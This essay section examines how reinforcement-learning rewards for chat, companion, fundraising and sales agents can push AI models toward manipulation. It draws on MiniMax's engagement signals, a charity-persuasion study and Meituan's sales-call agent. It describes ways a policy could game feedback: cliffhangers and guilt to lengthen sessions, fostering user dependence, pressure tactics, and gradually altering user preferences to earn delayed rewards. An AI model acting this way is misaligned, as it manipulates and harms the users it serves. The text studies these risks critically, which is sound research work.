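MiniMax describes the engagement signals in its role-play products in more technical detail. These signals come from its annotators and include likes and dislikes, requests for a new reply, number of turns and session length. Models trained directly on the raw signals tended to pick up extreme, low-quality patterns such as controversial or clickbait content. Others drifted towards an average style and lost variety.

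MiniMax therefore groups the annotators by how active they are, how they interact and when they use the product. Otherwise, a model might get credit for a session that was long only because the annotator had a free evening. The company also found that session length predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier signal. One possible reason is that a frustrated user can send many short messages, while an absorbed one may spend minutes on a single reply.

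But users can be satisfied without benefiting. Someone who neglects their friends for a companion character may have long sessions and rate every one highly. The link between session length and satisfaction could also weaken once a model is trained on session length, because cliffhangers or guilt about leaving could lengthen sessions without making them better. MiniMax doesn't publish how strong the link is or test how it changes under training.

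It does stop training early, as soon as the model's replies become noticeably less varied, which in role-play often happens by the second pass through the data. This limits how far the model can exploit the signal. But a drop in variety is a poor warning sign for manipulation, because a policy could make people dependent in many different ways.

### Whose consequences count?

So far, the reward has at least pretended to represent the user's interests. In sales and fundraising, it often represents someone else's.

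Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, used the same method to train Qwen3-14B for three tasks: emotional support, persuading people to donate to charity, and bargaining over second-hand goods. Their simulated user has explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, which change only when the policy tries to influence them. Questions and friendly remarks can affect the user's feelings but not those beliefs.

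For emotional support, the reward combines how much the user's feelings improve with how practical the resulting plan is. For donations, the reward is 1 if the user makes a voluntary commitment that still stands at the end of the conversation, and 0 otherwise. In bargaining, the policy plays the buyer and the simulated user plays the seller. The policy earns more when the user accepts a lower price, which is a worse result for the user.

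Reinforcement learning changed the policy's behaviour to suit each reward. In emotional support, the share of its turns that used gentle, supportive strategies rose from 43.2% to 54.4%. In fundraising, the share of turns that pushed towards a commitment rose from 25.8% to 33.6%. The share of users who committed rose from 43% to 46%, a small gain on 100 test scenarios. But human raters found the trained policy more persuasive than three systems based on the larger GPT-5.5, so the training probably made it more persuasive.

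A donation can be a good thing, and the word "voluntary" rules out open coercion, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the donor can afford it, whether the arguments were accurate, or whether the donor is glad about it a month later. Ma and colleagues warn that such systems could exert undue influence on real people and don't consider theirs ready for deployment.

*Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent at Meituan to make sales calls, asking restaurants to join a paid promotion and couriers to join a bonus scheme for busy hours. The agent's reward is +1 if the simulated user accepts and −1 if not.

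The simulator partly protects against bad sales tactics. Each user has three to six hidden concerns, such as the cost, and becomes much more willing to accept only when the agent resolves one of them. Harmful replies and exaggerated promises make the user less willing. The reward therefore indirectly reflects the user's own goals, because the agent has to address real objections to win.

During training, one view of the policy is given the hidden concerns, and the ordinary view, which is given only the conversation, is trained to imitate it. The method also assigns credit to individual turns based on changes in the user's willingness. With Qwen3-8B, acceptance rose from 26.2% to 48.5% among restaurants and from 22.2% to 44.3% among couriers. Ordinary GRPO reached 30.5% and 24.7%, respectively.

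Rewarding the agent based on the simulated users' reactions seems to have made it more considerate, because those users disliked pressure. When the researchers removed the credit for individual turns from a 4-billion-parameter version, acceptance among restaurants fell from 46.3% to 42.2%. When they also removed the reward for the final decision, it fell to 38.7%. Judges scored both reduced versions slightly higher on initiative but lower on communication, and the researchers call the resulting style overly aggressive. If the simulated users had given in to pressure, the same kind of reward would have taught the agent to use more of it.

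An agent can use its skill at guessing unspoken concerns for the user's benefit or its own. If it senses that a restaurant owner is worried about costs, it can explain the fees clearly or avoid the subject. The simulator's rules favour explaining them, but the final reward is +1 even if the promotion later loses the owner money. A developer could withhold part of the reward until the owner has seen the results and had a chance to cancel. The reward would then depend partly on the owner's experience, but it still wouldn't distinguish satisfied owners from those who keep paying because cancelling is too much trouble.

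### Does waiting for the outcome help?

Collecting feedback later, as RLHS does, removes some incentives to manipulate. If a chatbot falsely confirms a restaurant reservation, even a gullible user won't reward the lie after arriving at the restaurant, because the reservation is missing regardless of what the user believed.

A delay works less well against the reply about subtitles, because the user skips the festival, has a pleasant evening at home and never learns what they missed or that the booking had failed. Judging the advice properly would require comparing that evening with the one they would have had at the festival.

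Waiting also gives the policy more time to change what the user wants. The earlier formula for a rating after the outcome, Σ W(s) × U(s), treated the value U(s) of each outcome to the user as fixed, which suited a customer who simply needed 8K resolution. Over months of conversation, a more realistic formula is

later rating ≈ Σ W(s) × U_later(s)

and the policy can influence U_later. Suppose that a new user of a companion app values an evening with friends at 3 and an evening with the companion at 2. After a year, the values are 1 and 4, and the user stays at home. By the original values the user has lost 1 point, but by the later ones they have gained 3. Feedback after a year would reward the companion for the change.

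Using the original values instead would remove that reward, but it would also penalise a teacher whose student slowly comes to love mathematics. Williams and colleagues distinguish feedback gaming, which exploits weaknesses a user already has, from feedback tampering, which changes the person more deeply, for instance by altering their preferences. They describe their own results as gaming. A delayed reward can reduce gaming but make tampering more rewarding.

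Whether training would produce such long-term strategies is an open question. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two turns, but training was unstable, and they suspect their method was too weak for the longer task. Better methods for long conversations, which developers have good reasons to want, would also make it easier for a policy to learn to influence users gradually.

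The false confirmation doesn't need a delayed rating, because the developer could check the restaurant's booking system immediately and give it no reward. There is no similar record of whether a user has become dependent. The developer could count evenings spent with friends, but the policy would then earn reward for sending people out, including those who had good reasons to stay at home.
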